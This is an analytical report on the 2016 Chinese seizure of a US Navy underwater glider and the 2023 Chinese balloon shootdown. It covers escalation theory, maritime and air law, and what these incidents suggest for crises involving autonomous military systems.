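# US–China incidents over unmanned platforms and what they suggest for crises involving autonomous military systems

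## Background: unmanned craft, autonomy and how incidents escalate

In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the sea off the Philippines. The glider was a slow craft that moved by changing its buoyancy and gathered ocean data. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Nobody was aboard either craft, the two governments disagreed about what each was for, and both incidents caused political anger. The question for this report is whether these incidents are any guide to a crisis over a military system that chooses its own actions.

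Such systems are becoming a larger part of military planning. The Pentagon intends to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, US Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a memorandum under which the command would reach initial operational capability on 1 October 2027, although Congress must authorise a new command of this kind.

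### From drifting craft to autonomous systems

An unmanned platform is any vehicle or craft with no people aboard. Some simply drift with the wind or current once released. In a remotely operated system, a human orders the important actions as they happen, as when a pilot flies a surveillance drone from a distant ground station. An autonomous system selects some of its own actions after launch. This category ranges from vehicles that correct their own course between two points to weapons that pick their own targets.

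The 2023 balloon belongs near the drifting end of the scale, since the wind mostly carried it and any steering was limited. The 2016 glider is closer to the autonomous end. Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, write in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea* that underwater vehicles of its kind navigate either autonomously or remotely. A glider typically holds a course set by its operators and surfaces at intervals to report. It is autonomous only in a limited sense, because it makes small navigational choices but none about how to treat another ship. Neither craft was an autonomous weapon, and people made every decision to seize, shoot, protest or hand back.

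The Pentagon classifies weapons by who selects the target. Under its Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon can also do this, but a person monitors it and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) shows how these categories can be hard to apply in practice. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets without help, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each attack. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator conducts its strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report described its use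 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. If an operator selects a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive, the directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt the tanks individually. A White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

How autonomous a weapon is depends partly on its orders, which a rival cannot see. An aircraft looks the same on radar whether a person is approving each step or no one is.

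### What counts as escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a dispute that crosses a threshold at least one side regards as significant. The two sides may disagree about where those thresholds are. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, for example, planners chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major step up in the war. Under this definition, nonviolent acts such as cancelling a visit or imposing a new sanction can also be escalation.

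RAND distinguishes three kinds of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a government acts knowing that it will or may raise the stakes. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British economy. The campaign helped bring the United States into the war.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the side that acts does not foresee the effect on the other. In late 1950 United Nations forces pushed into North Korea after their leaders had considered and dismissed the chance that China would intervene, and China sent in its army. Later research in Chinese records suggests that the threshold for Beijing was the 38th parallel, far south of the Chinese border. Historians had long assumed that the advance towards the Yalu River, on that border, had provoked China.

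Accidental escalation follows from an event that no one in authority ordered. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. The Berlin raid was deliberate, so accidental escalation can lead to deliberate escalation. RAND also counts escalation as accidental when a front-line unit misunderstands or ignores what its leaders want. If an autonomous system attacked something its commanders never meant it to attack, that would also be accidental escalation, even if every component worked as designed.

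The remedy depends on the kind of escalation. A government can deter a deliberate act by threatening to punish it or deny it any benefit. Deterrence doesn't prevent an act that the people taking it don't see as escalatory, so governments need to make thresholds clear beforehand. They sometimes do this through confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misreading, such as notifying a rival of exercises or keeping a communication line open. Training, reliable equipment and clear rules on the use of force help prevent accidents. These remedies can conflict. RAND warned that a measure meant to reassure may look like reluctance to fight, and that efforts to deter a rival may make accidents more likely.

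States also use grey-zone actions, which are coercive acts that stay below the level that would normally bring an armed response. Seizing an unmanned craft is an obvious candidate. Incidents can escalate a crisis, but wars rarely begin without a decision by policymakers, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) noted. The realistic risks of an incident involving a glider or a balloon are a diplomatic rupture, a broken channel of communication or a worse incident next time.

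### No crew, unclear purpose and domestic anger

Attacking an unmanned craft removes the strongest motive for revenge, since its owner loses no one. But the absence of a crew also removes a reason for caution, both in sending the craft and in seizing or destroying it. *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), presented four scenarios to former officials and military practitioners. Most initially said that an attack on an unmanned aircraft would bring the same retaliation as an attack on a crewed one, but they drew distinctions as the discussion went on. For instance, they largely agreed that a naval commander facing a possible threat would be more willing to shoot down an approaching aircraft if it had no pilot aboard. A remote pilot may not feel threatened by a warning manoeuvre, or even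 see it, which leaves few options short of firing.

Some incidents involving drones have escalated and others have not. The American response was muted when Iran claimed to have forced down a US surveillance drone inside Iranian airspace. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had flown in from Syria, then bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli jets, and Israel attacked twelve more targets. CSIS treats this as a warning about how far an incident with an unmanned platform can spread. It is weaker evidence about the effect of losing a drone, because Israel said the drone was armed and the fighting grew through strikes on bases and on a crewed aircraft.

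Doubt about a craft's purpose can likewise calm a dispute or worsen it. If nobody can prove what the craft was for, both governments can accept a harmless explanation and close the matter, but each can also believe the worst, particularly if the other's past conduct has made it suspicious. *Marine Data Collection* (2024), by lawyers at the US military's Indo-Pacific Command (USINDOPACOM), cites a count of 64 Chinese survey vessels, over 80 per cent of which had shown "dual-use" behaviour or links to Beijing's geopolitical aims. It warns that mixing science with such aims may increase the risk of miscalculation. An officer who knows those figures will be slow to accept that a Chinese research craft is only doing research.

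Public anger can push a leader to respond more harshly than the loss of a machine warrants, and make it harder to back down afterwards. *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describes escalation as self-reinforcing because, once a crisis has started, not losing becomes a goal in itself. Public anger may also help end a crisis, because a rival who sees that the other leader cannot back down may give way early. Destroying an unmanned craft may also satisfy the public with consequences that both governments can tolerate, whereas the consequences of killing a crew would probably be harder to tolerate.

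### The law of sea and air zones

A state is sovereign in its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast, though foreign ships may pass through peacefully. It is also sovereign in its national airspace, above its land and territorial sea, where foreign aircraft, including balloons, have no such right of passage and need permission. The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) lies beyond the territorial sea and extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea 1982*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, gives the coastal state sovereign rights over natural resources in the EEZ, while other states keep certain rights and freedoms there. The high seas lie beyond the EEZ. The United States treats the air above an EEZ as international. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Maritime Territorial and Exclusive Economic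 Zone (EEZ) Disputes Involving China* (2015), it also holds that coastal states may regulate economic activity in the zone but not foreign military activity.

The glider was in the Philippines' EEZ, where the United States says its navy may operate freely, but the balloon was over US territory, where China had no right to send it without US consent.

Sovereign immunity exempts a state's military craft, and its other government craft on non-commercial service, from seizure or jurisdiction by other states. It gives no right to enter another country's airspace. Whether it covers small uncrewed craft is disputed. Kraska and Pedrozo accept that the glider was not a warship, because the Law of the Sea Convention's definition of a warship requires a crew. They argue that it was still immune as a government vessel on non-commercial service, and they cite treaties that define "vessel" broadly. Mark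 Valencia, of China's National Institute for South China Sea Studies, replied in The Diplomat that the convention never defines "vessel". He added that the collision regulations on which the Americans rely refer to craft usable as "a means of transportation on water", which a glider plainly is not. The American reading seems to fit the rule's purpose better, since the rule protects state property on state business, but the text was written for crewed ships.

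The longest-running dispute is over surveys. The convention lets a coastal state require consent for "marine scientific research" in its EEZ but does not define military or hydrographic surveys. USINDOPACOM divides data collection at sea into four kinds.

| Kind of data collection | Coastal state's power over it in the EEZ, on the American view |
|---|---|
| Marine scientific research | Foreign states must give notice and obtain consent |
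| Exploration for resources, and their exploitation | Exclusive control |
| Non-commercial military surveys, and hydrographic surveys for charts and safe navigation | None |
| Operational oceanography: routine observation for weather and climate | None |

China rejects this division, arguing that work such as sonar mapping has both military and scientific uses and so counts as marine scientific research, the American Foreign Policy Council reports. Eurasia Review's *China’s Dilemma Regarding Regime Of Marine Scientific Research In The EEZ* gives the reasoning behind this position, which is that the consent rule exists because ocean data may have economic value or may harm the coastal state's security, and a navy's data can do both. The National People's Congress' *Exclusive Economic Zone and Continental Shelf Act* (1998) claims the full 200-mile zone, and USINDOPACOM reads that act, together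 with a 2002 law on surveying and mapping, as requiring permission for any data collection. Most governments side with Washington, but by the American Foreign Policy Council's count, 26 countries besides China insist on consent for foreign military activities.

The disagreement has produced confrontations at sea. In March 2009 a Chinese patrol vessel intercepted USNS *Impeccable*, which was conducting a military survey in China's EEZ, and told it by radio that it needed Chinese permission. China's practice is hard to reconcile with its position. *The United States, China, and Freedom of Navigation* cites an American commander who confirmed that the Chinese navy had begun "reciprocating" US voyages into China's EEZ.

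Both legal positions fit the glider awkwardly. Its instruments can measure temperature and salinity for a scientist or a submarine force, so its legal category depends on a purpose that nobody can determine by examining the craft. A Pentagon spokesman said that the glider was collecting "unclassified scientific data", but, as Valencia observed in The Diplomat, scientific research is the one description that would have required Philippine consent. Beijing's rule does not help Beijing much either, because it gives the coastal state authority over surveys. In the waters off Subic Bay that state was the Philippines, whose defence secretary said that both navies needed Manila's permission.

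### When a past case is a usable precedent

A past incident is a useful precedent for a crisis over an autonomous system if the same causes would be at work. A similar machine is not enough. If the glider incident stayed small because nobody was hurt, that lesson would apply when a rival hauls an autonomous vehicle out of the water, but it would give no reason to expect restraint after such a vehicle had sunk a patrol boat. If the balloon caused a crisis because so many people could see it, its software hardly matters, and any conspicuous craft might cause a similar crisis.

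With only two cases that differ in several ways, it is hard to tell what caused any difference in how the disputes went. China seized the glider at sea in a third country's exclusive economic zone and returned it within days, while the United States destroyed the balloon after it had flown in full view over US territory. These two uncrewed incidents provide even less evidence than the three historical crises between nuclear-armed powers used in a later RAND study, excerpted on the security site OODA Loop. That study noted that its three cases were not a comprehensive sample of the ways such crises can escalate or subside.

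Cases without unmanned craft can also meet the same test. In August 1964, two crewed American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against attacks that, as RAND notes, never took place, and the United States bombed North Vietnamese naval facilities in response. People have a similar fear about autonomous weapons, that they will misread a situation and act before anyone has checked. On that point, the destroyers may be a better precedent than the balloon.

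## The Chinese seizure of an American underwater glider in December 2016

On 15 December 2016 the USNS *Bowditch*, an American survey ship with a civilian crew, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. ASR-510, a Chinese navy submarine rescue and salvage ship, had been following the *Bowditch*, according to American officials cited in WUWF's *China Says It Will Return Seized U.S. Underwater Drone In 'Appropriate' Way*. While the Americans were bringing in one glider, ASR-510 launched a small boat, and its crew took the other from the water.

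Captain Jeff Davis, a Pentagon spokesman, told reporters that the whole encounter took place within 500 yards (Cronk, 2016, *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*). Neither side fired a shot. The *Bowditch* radioed repeatedly to ask for the glider back, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the messages but kept it. As they left, they said they were "returning to normal operations".

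### The demand and the return

The Pentagon made the seizure public on Friday 16 December. Its press secretary, Peter Cook, called the glider "a sovereign immune vessel of the United States" and demanded its immediate return. Davis said the glider was clearly marked and that the United States expected better of a professional military.

China's defence ministry said on Saturday that the crew of a naval lifeboat had found "unidentified equipment" and examined it to keep it from endangering passing ships. The crew then discovered that it was American, the ministry said, and China decided to return it "in an appropriate manner". According to Reuters' *China to Return Seized U.S. Drone* (2016), the ministry also complained that the United States was "hyping up" the incident, which it called unhelpful while the two sides were already in contact. The same day, Cook announced an understanding that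 China would return the glider, which he said the Pentagon had secured "through direct engagement with Chinese authorities". Perlez and Rosenberg (2016), in *China Agrees to Return Seized Drone, Ending Standoff, Pentagon Says*, treated the announcement as a sign that both countries wanted the matter closed.

On Monday, officials from both countries, including military leaders, were still working out the logistics of the return, according to Associated Press' *China returns U.S. sea drone* (2016). At midday on Tuesday 20 December, ASR-510 handed the glider to an American destroyer, USS *Mustin*, near where ASR-510's crew had taken it. It was still 19 December in Washington, the date given in DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return of U.S. Navy* (2016).

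The two governments described the glider's return differently. Blanchard (2016), in *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*, reported that China's defence ministry credited "friendly consultations" for the return. The foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said the case showed that the two militaries had "quite smooth communication channels". Cook repeated that the seizure was unlawful and called on China not to impede American activities again. He said the United States would keep investigating and would raise any findings through diplomatic talks and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea.

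### What the glider measured

The glider was a commercially available model that weighed about 60 kilograms and could stay underwater for up to five months. The US Navy owned about 130 of them, according to Blanchard. This one had just finished a pre-programmed survey route and was returning to the *Bowditch*.

The glider collected data on the water's temperature, salinity and clarity and on the speed of sound in it. Oceanographers use such readings to study currents and climate. Navies want them because submarines are found mainly by sound, and seawater bends sound. Sound travels faster in water that is warmer, saltier or under greater pressure, and it curves towards layers where it travels more slowly. Where warm surface water lies over cold water, this can bend a ship's sonar beam away from a submarine below. A navy that knows where these layers lie can better judge where to hide its own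 submarines and where to look for a rival's.

A single glider adds little to a navy's knowledge of the sea, but a navy can combine readings from many gliders into a detailed picture and use it to predict the routes that submarines will take. *China's UUV seizure was about undersea dominance*, published by BASIC, a British think tank that works on nuclear weapons, argues that this prospect worries China because its missile submarines are noisy and easy to follow. If China feared in a crisis that one of them was about to be sunk, it might use that submarine's nuclear weapons early.

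In written statements, Cook called the readings "military oceanographic data", which avoids the consent problem raised by Davis's word "scientific". The glider also belonged to a navy programme called Littoral Battlespace Sensing, according to *The Implications of China's Seizure of a U.S. Navy Drone* (Fravel, 2016). Given that name, Chinese officers were unlikely to regard the work as pure science.

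### Whether the seizure was lawful

The law professor Julian Ku (2016), in *The Nonexistent Legal Basis for China's Seizure of the U.S. Navy's Drone*, argued that the seizure was illegal even if China's most disputed claims were accepted. Ku wrote that the glider was outside the Philippines' territorial sea but inside its EEZ, where China would normally have no authority. China could base a claim only on Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef less than 200 nautical miles away. An international tribunal had ruled earlier in 2016 that the shoal is a rock, which entitles its owner to a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles but no EEZ.

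Ku then supposed that the tribunal was wrong, that China did have an EEZ there, and that China could bar foreign military surveillance from it. China claims this right, although Ku thought the Law of the Sea Convention plainly contradicts it. He still doubted that the glider was conducting surveillance, since it only gathered ocean data. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the Pentagon itself called the data military, and the data can help a navy track submarines. He argued more convincingly that if the Chinese suspected surveillance, they could have warned the *Bowditch*, which was close enough to hail easily, and told it to stop or leave, but they did neither.

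The claim of sovereign immunity doesn't depend on where the glider was or what it was doing. Ku held that immunity would have protected it even in China's territorial waters.

Kraska and Pedrozo, the two Naval War College lawyers, reached the same conclusion by treating the glider as an immune vessel, though not a "warship", and said that its immunity did not depend on the status of the ship that launched it. They also accused China of two further breaches, failing to show "due regard" for another state's lawful use of the sea and closing in on a vessel that the collision rules required its sailors to avoid. They wanted Washington to warn Beijing that it would treat any future interference with survey ships or reconnaissance aircraft as a hostile act, to which American forces might respond in self-defence. Cook's statements contained no such warning. If the government had issued one, the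 next such seizure could have forced an American captain to choose between firing on a small boat and leaving his government's public threat unenforced.

Other lawyers were less sure that a glider is a vessel. In *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, Schmitt and Goddard (2017) pointed out that the Law of the Sea Convention seems to assume a crew, since it requires every ship to have a qualified master and officers. Some pollution treaties cover almost anything that floats, but those definitions were written to limit pollution. Schmitt and Goddard concluded that it was too early to say whether the convention treats unmanned craft as ships.

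They nevertheless thought the American claim to immunity was sound, because international law protects state property whether or not it is a ship. That seems the best ground for the claim, since it avoids the argument about definitions. Germany's naval manual takes a narrower view, under which an unmanned craft is immune to the extent that an immune ship controls it. The *Bowditch* was immune, but a glider on a pre-programmed route is less clearly under the ship's control than one the crew is steering.

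In The Diplomat, Mark Valencia supported the case for requiring Philippine consent by citing Article 258 of the convention, which applies the consent rules for marine research to the use of any "scientific research installation or equipment". He also asked whether releasing gliders near other ships showed due regard for their safety. Harry Roque, a Philippine congressman and international lawyer, urged his government to protest both countries' conduct. But these arguments concern what the United States owed the Philippines and other users of the sea, and they don't give China a right to take and keep the glider.

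China justified the seizure on safety grounds. Valencia linked this to Article 94 of the convention, which requires states to ensure safety at sea, but that article concerns ships flying a state's own flag and gives no obvious power to remove another navy's equipment. The facts also count against this explanation. The *Bowditch* was a few hundred yards away, and its crew was recovering a second glider and radioed that the first was theirs. Even if the Chinese boat's crew mistook the glider for debris, the radio calls should have corrected them.

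Beijing gave a second explanation that is hard to reconcile with the first. On Saturday the defence ministry described the glider as unidentified equipment, but also demanded that the United States stop its surveillance and surveys near China. On Tuesday Hua said of those activities, "I think this is the cause of this or similar incidents." If American surveillance was the cause, the Chinese sailors probably knew whose glider they were taking.

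### Later rules on unmanned vessels

The US military's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* already treated unmanned craft as immune in 2016, and its 2017 edition called them "sovereign immune craft". Under the 2022 edition, all of the navy's unmanned systems are immune from foreign jurisdiction (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022). A ship can also now be a warship without anyone aboard, provided that a commissioned officer commands it and a crew under military discipline operates it, remotely if necessary.

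Pedrozo, who had accepted in 2016 that the glider was not a warship, co-wrote the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), which explains the change. Warship status matters most in war, when only warships may lawfully attack or capture other ships. That status would have made little difference to the glider, which had the same claim to immunity under the old text. The glider would probably not qualify as a warship under the new text either, since the Pentagon said civilian contractors were operating it.

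The handbook sets out the American position and doesn't bind other countries. Valencia (2022), in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, objected that Washington cannot make a drone a warship by declaring it one. He urged the United States to negotiate the rules with China and Russia instead, and warned that coastal states could pass their own laws against military drones in their waters.

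Specialists in naval warfare also disagree. Some of the experts updating the San Remo Manual, a widely used guide to the law of war at sea, strongly opposed counting certain unmanned craft as warships. Others left to write the rival Newport Manual, which lets any state designate an unmanned craft as a warship. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, one of those who left, defends that choice in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. He argues that the crew requirement goes back to the abolition of privateering, the practice of licensing private ships, often with criminals among their crews, to attack enemy trade. On this reading, the rule is meant to ensure military discipline, which a remote crew can have. *From technology to law*, a study of armed sea drones, reads the convention more literally and argues that a warship needs a crew physically aboard and that armed drones are closer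 to weapons such as naval mines. Ukraine has sunk several Russian ships with sea drones but does not appear to have classified the drones as warships.

More governments now treat unmanned surface craft as ships for at least some purposes. Britain registered 23 as vessels in 2021, and Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, found similar policies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. They concluded that five allied countries were too few to establish a rule of customary international law, which rests on the general practice of states.

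The first global code for autonomous ships also does not change the glider's status. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted safety standards for remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships. They took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code, and IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 2032 as the expected date for a binding version. Friedman's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) notes that the code does not apply to warships. A naval glider is also neither a cargo ship nor a surface ship.

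A navy that seized the same glider today would therefore face a firmer American claim of immunity but no new international rule. The risk has grown more for larger craft that the United States might designate as warships. An attack on a warship is more serious than the theft of an instrument, but Baird Maritime's *Unmanned vessels* raises the question of whether a state could claim self-defence if the attack killed nobody. Governments that disagree on this could easily misjudge each other. Immunity would also protect a rival's craft. BASIC pointed out that if Chinese drones began trailing American submarines, the United States could do little about them without breaking the rule it had invoked for the glider.

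### Trump's posts and the Taiwan call

The seizure came during an American presidential transition. About two weeks earlier, President-elect Donald Trump had taken a congratulatory call from President Tsai Ing-wen of Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. It was the first such call since the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in 1979, and China lodged a protest. Trump had also questioned whether the United States should keep accepting that Taiwan is part of "one China".

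On Saturday 17 December Trump wrote on Twitter that China had stolen a navy research drone and taken it to China in an "unpresidented act". He deleted the post and reposted it with the spelling corrected. About eleven hours later, going by the times listed in *United States Confronts China over Seizure of Unmanned Drone* (2017), and after the Pentagon had announced that China would return the glider, he wrote that the United States did not want it back and added, "let them keep it!"

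The first post accused China of theft, in stronger language than the Pentagon's, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson denied the accusation, according to DW's *China returns US sea drone* (2016). But the second post undercut the Pentagon's demand for the return of American property. BASIC took it as a sign that Trump was willing to appease China, although it could equally have been a show of contempt for the deal. The handover went ahead despite both posts.

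Trump could not act on his anger until he took office on 20 January. President Barack Obama's administration was handling the dispute, and the Pentagon had already reached its understanding with Beijing. A sitting president who had written the same posts would have been asked what he intended to do, so the calm outcome is weak evidence that leaders can express anger publicly about a lost machine without consequences.

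### Why China took it, and who gave the order

The evidence that China seized the glider because of Trump's call with Taiwan's president is circumstantial. The seizure came soon after the call, and Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, and others suggested that Beijing wanted to punish Trump for it and test how he would respond in the South China Sea. China had tested new American administrations before, and by seizing an unmanned platform it could test this one without hurting anyone. But ASR-510 took the glider from the US Navy while Obama was still president, and Chinese officials publicly blamed American surveillance, which long predated Trump.

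BASIC thought the main cause was the contest over submarines. China wants a protected area in the South China Sea for its missile submarines, and taking one glider might discourage the United States from sending more. A Chinese navy commodore told the New York Times that the glider was part of an American effort to track Chinese submarines. Yang Yi, a retired Chinese admiral, said, "If China needs to take it, we'll take it." Both men spoke after the seizure, so their remarks may show how Chinese officers justified it more than why it happened. The Chinese navy also took the glider outside the waters that China claims, which fits this theory poorly because a warning to stay out of those waters would have been clearer inside them.

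A third possibility is that the Chinese navy wanted the technology. Gregory Poling, who directs the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a research group, said China might hope to copy any advanced equipment aboard. BASIC had at first suggested the same, but thought this much less likely after learning that the glider was a commercial product. Still, the boat's crew could not have known whether the Americans had added unusual sensors, and the Chinese had the glider for five days.

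Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the location rules out an attempt to enforce Chinese maritime claims. The seizure took place well east of the nine-dash line, which marks China's claim to the South China Sea on its official maps. The defence ministry's statement supports him, since the ministry referred to "related waters" instead of using its usual phrase for waters under Chinese jurisdiction. Fravel went a little too far in concluding that without a legal basis the seizure could only be "a purely political act". A captain who simply wanted to inspect American equipment would also have lacked a legal basis, and his motive would not have been political in Fravel's sense.

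Fravel, more cautiously, thought that the quick return, with little acrimony, suggested the seizure may have lacked approval at the highest levels. Leaders who had planned a confrontation might have kept the glider longer or demanded something for it. But they might also have planned a brief seizure to make a point, then returned the glider before the dispute could grow. The quick return therefore offers only modest support for a local decision.

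If leaders in Beijing ordered the seizure to send a message, it was a deliberate act that Washington might hope to deter next time. If ASR-510's captain or a regional commander exceeded his orders, it was closer to accidental escalation, and the remedy would be clearer instructions to Chinese crews. Fravel observed that the seizure sent the United States much the same message either way. China had mostly relied on verbal and diplomatic warnings, with occasional confrontations in waters where it claimed some authority. It now appeared willing to confront the US Navy outside those waters.

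The public statements of December 2016 also do not establish when the Chinese crew first knew that the glider was American, whether anyone ashore told them to keep it after the *Bowditch* called, or what Chinese technicians did with it before the handover. The terms of the understanding are unclear too, including whether the United States offered anything in return. China's defence ministry declined to give Reuters more details of the handover.

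## The balloon's flight in 2023 and the decision to shoot it down

The joint US–Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) picked up the balloon on radar as it approached Alaska. It entered American airspace there on Saturday 28 January 2023, crossed western Canada, and re-entered American airspace over Idaho on Tuesday 31 January. On Wednesday it was over Montana, which has one of the country's three fields of nuclear missile silos, as PBS's *China says balloon spotted over U.S. for meteorological research* noted. It then drifted south-east for three days. An F-22 fighter shot it down off South Carolina at 2:39 p.m. on Saturday 4 February, the time given in U.S. Northern Command's *Statement from Gen. Glen VanHerck* (2023).

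American officials later disclosed that they had been tracking the balloon since its launch from the Chinese island of Hainan in mid-January. It first entered American airspace five days before the government told the public. In a briefing transcribed in Erickson's *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023), VanHerck said that from the beginning he had "a good indication that it was a surveillance balloon". He kept the Pentagon and the Canadian military informed but saw no physical threat. On 9 February, defence officials told a Senate Appropriations Committee hearing, *The People's Republic of China's High Altitude Surveillance Efforts* (2023), that the military first briefed President Joe Biden on the balloon on 31 January, three days after it reached Alaska.

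Past experience partly explains the delay. Officials told CNN (2023) that the military attached little importance to the balloon at first because it had often seen Chinese balloons enter American airspace. VanHerck, however, said that NORAD had failed to detect four previous balloons, three during Donald Trump's presidency and one early in Biden's, and had learned of them only later from intelligence agencies. Bertrand and Lillis reported in *US developed method to track China's spy balloon fleet within last year* that analysts had searched old data for signals like those from the balloon that flew in Biden's first year, and had used the results to develop a way to track the fleet. The two accounts may differ because intelligence officials were following balloons that NORAD's radars had missed.

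The public found out because people could see the balloon. On Wednesday 1 February the authorities halted commercial flights around Billings, Montana, for several hours while the military responded. A local man, Chase Doak, filmed a white spot in the sky from his driveway and alerted the *Billings Gazette*. The next afternoon the Pentagon called reporters to a briefing with less than an hour's notice, according to the Washington Examiner's *China expresses surprise as 'spy balloon' floating over Montana casts shadow* (2023). One official told CNN that a reason for going public was "that people were just going to see the damn thing". Secretary of State Antony Blinken had summoned China's senior diplomat in Washington on Wednesday evening, so the two governments had less than a day to deal with the matter privately.

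### Why the military waited for water

Biden was initially inclined to shoot the balloon down. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed him on Tuesday, and Biden asked for options. According to the U.S. Air Force, he authorised the military on Wednesday to destroy it as soon as it could do so without undue risk to people below. Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin advised him to wait until the balloon was over the sea.

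Lieutenant General Douglas Sims, director of operations for the Joint Staff, told the senators that the military had rated the risk from Chinese intelligence collection as low to moderate, and the risk to people on the ground from a shootdown as moderate to significant. The balloon carried more than 2,000 pounds of equipment at about 60,000 feet, and modelling indicated that debris could land anywhere in an area of perhaps 20 miles by 20 miles. Sims said that even in combat, American forces would not take such a shot unless they could clear the ground first.

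The military thought it could limit what the balloon collected. It knew the balloon's path, so it could cover equipment and restrict sensitive communications before the balloon arrived. VanHerck also judged that the balloon added little to what China could already gather by other technical means. Sims compared it unfavourably with satellites in low orbit, but Senator Susan Collins pressed him on the balloon's ability to linger over a site for longer than a satellite can.

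Waiting also gave the United States time to study the balloon. VanHerck received special authority to gather intelligence on it inside the country, which the military normally may not do. A U-2 spy plane, which can fly higher than the balloon, photographed it from above. Biden also wanted to recover as much of the payload as possible, and officials thought it would survive a fall into water better than one onto land. Senator John Hoeven asked whether aircraft could have forced the balloon down intact. Sims replied that the military had no means of capturing it and no weapon that would have made its fall less dangerous.

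NASA estimated that debris could travel six or seven miles, so the military planned to attack about six miles offshore, well inside American territorial waters. Aviation authorities closed a large block of airspace and halted traffic at three airports in the Carolinas. The F-22 fired one AIM-9X missile, which VanHerck preferred to the longer-range AIM-120 for its smaller warhead. The wreckage sank in about 47 feet of water. Michigan Public (2023) reported on 14 February that crews had recovered all the priority sensors and electronics they had identified. By 17 February the investigation had moved from searching for wreckage to analysing it (Copp and Baldor, 2023).

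The main structure fell within an area about 1,500 metres square, far smaller than the modelling had suggested. This does not show that the military could have fired over empty land, because lighter debris spread further and the military could not have known beforehand how compact the main wreckage would be. VanHerck said that he had no weapons data for shooting at a balloon of this kind.

### The case for acting earlier

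The senators at the February hearing were most critical of the decision to let the balloon cross Alaska. Collins said it defied belief that the military had found no safe opportunity to shoot it down before South Carolina, when so much of Alaska is sparsely populated. Lisa Murkowski, who represents Alaska, thought China would conclude that it could fly over the state freely until it reached somewhere the Pentagon considered more sensitive. Hoeven thought that judging each intrusion by its location and apparent threat invited rivals to test what they could get away with. Brian Schatz of Hawaii wanted the government to announce that it would respond with immediate force to any intentional military violation of American airspace.

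Assistant Secretary of Defense Melissa Dalton replied that a shootdown near Alaska would have made recovery much harder. Off the Aleutian Islands, the seabed drops quickly from about 150 feet to more than 18,000 feet, the winter water is close to freezing, and ice covers the northern Bering Sea. Sims added that a shot can't be taken back and that other countries might copy an American policy of shooting first.

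These are good reasons for having waited, but they may not explain why nobody fired on 28 January. VanHerck said he took no immediate action because the balloon showed no hostile act or intent, not because he lacked time. Sims confirmed that VanHerck had the authority to destroy it if he judged it a threat. The president could not weigh recovery against sovereignty while the balloon was over Alaska because he had not yet been briefed. The critics therefore have a stronger case that the news took too long to reach him than that a shot over Alaska would plainly have been better.

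Their argument about deterrence is harder to judge. China may have learned from the earlier flights that the United States would tolerate balloons, as Senator Jon Tester of Montana suggested. But if NORAD didn't detect those flights at the time, the United States never chose to tolerate them. Shooting this balloon down near Alaska might have avoided the public spectacle over Montana, but the United States would probably have lost much of the evidence of what the balloon carried.

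### What the balloon was

VanHerck said the balloon was up to 200 feet tall and compared its payload to a regional airliner in size. Most accounts put its altitude at about 60,000 feet, though an official told CBS News it was about 66,000. Both figures are well above commercial air traffic. Solar panels and equipment hung from a metal truss beneath the balloon. American officials also saw small motors and propellers, and concluded from them that China had some control over its path.

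A balloon's operators can steer it by raising or lowering it into winds that blow in a different direction, and small motors can push it slightly to one side. VanHerck believed that the Chinese had used this limited ability to put the balloon in winds that would carry it over places they wanted to see. Changing height steers a balloon only if the winds at different heights differ enough, and Rodger Farley, a retired NASA engineer, told the New York Times that they may not differ enough in winter.

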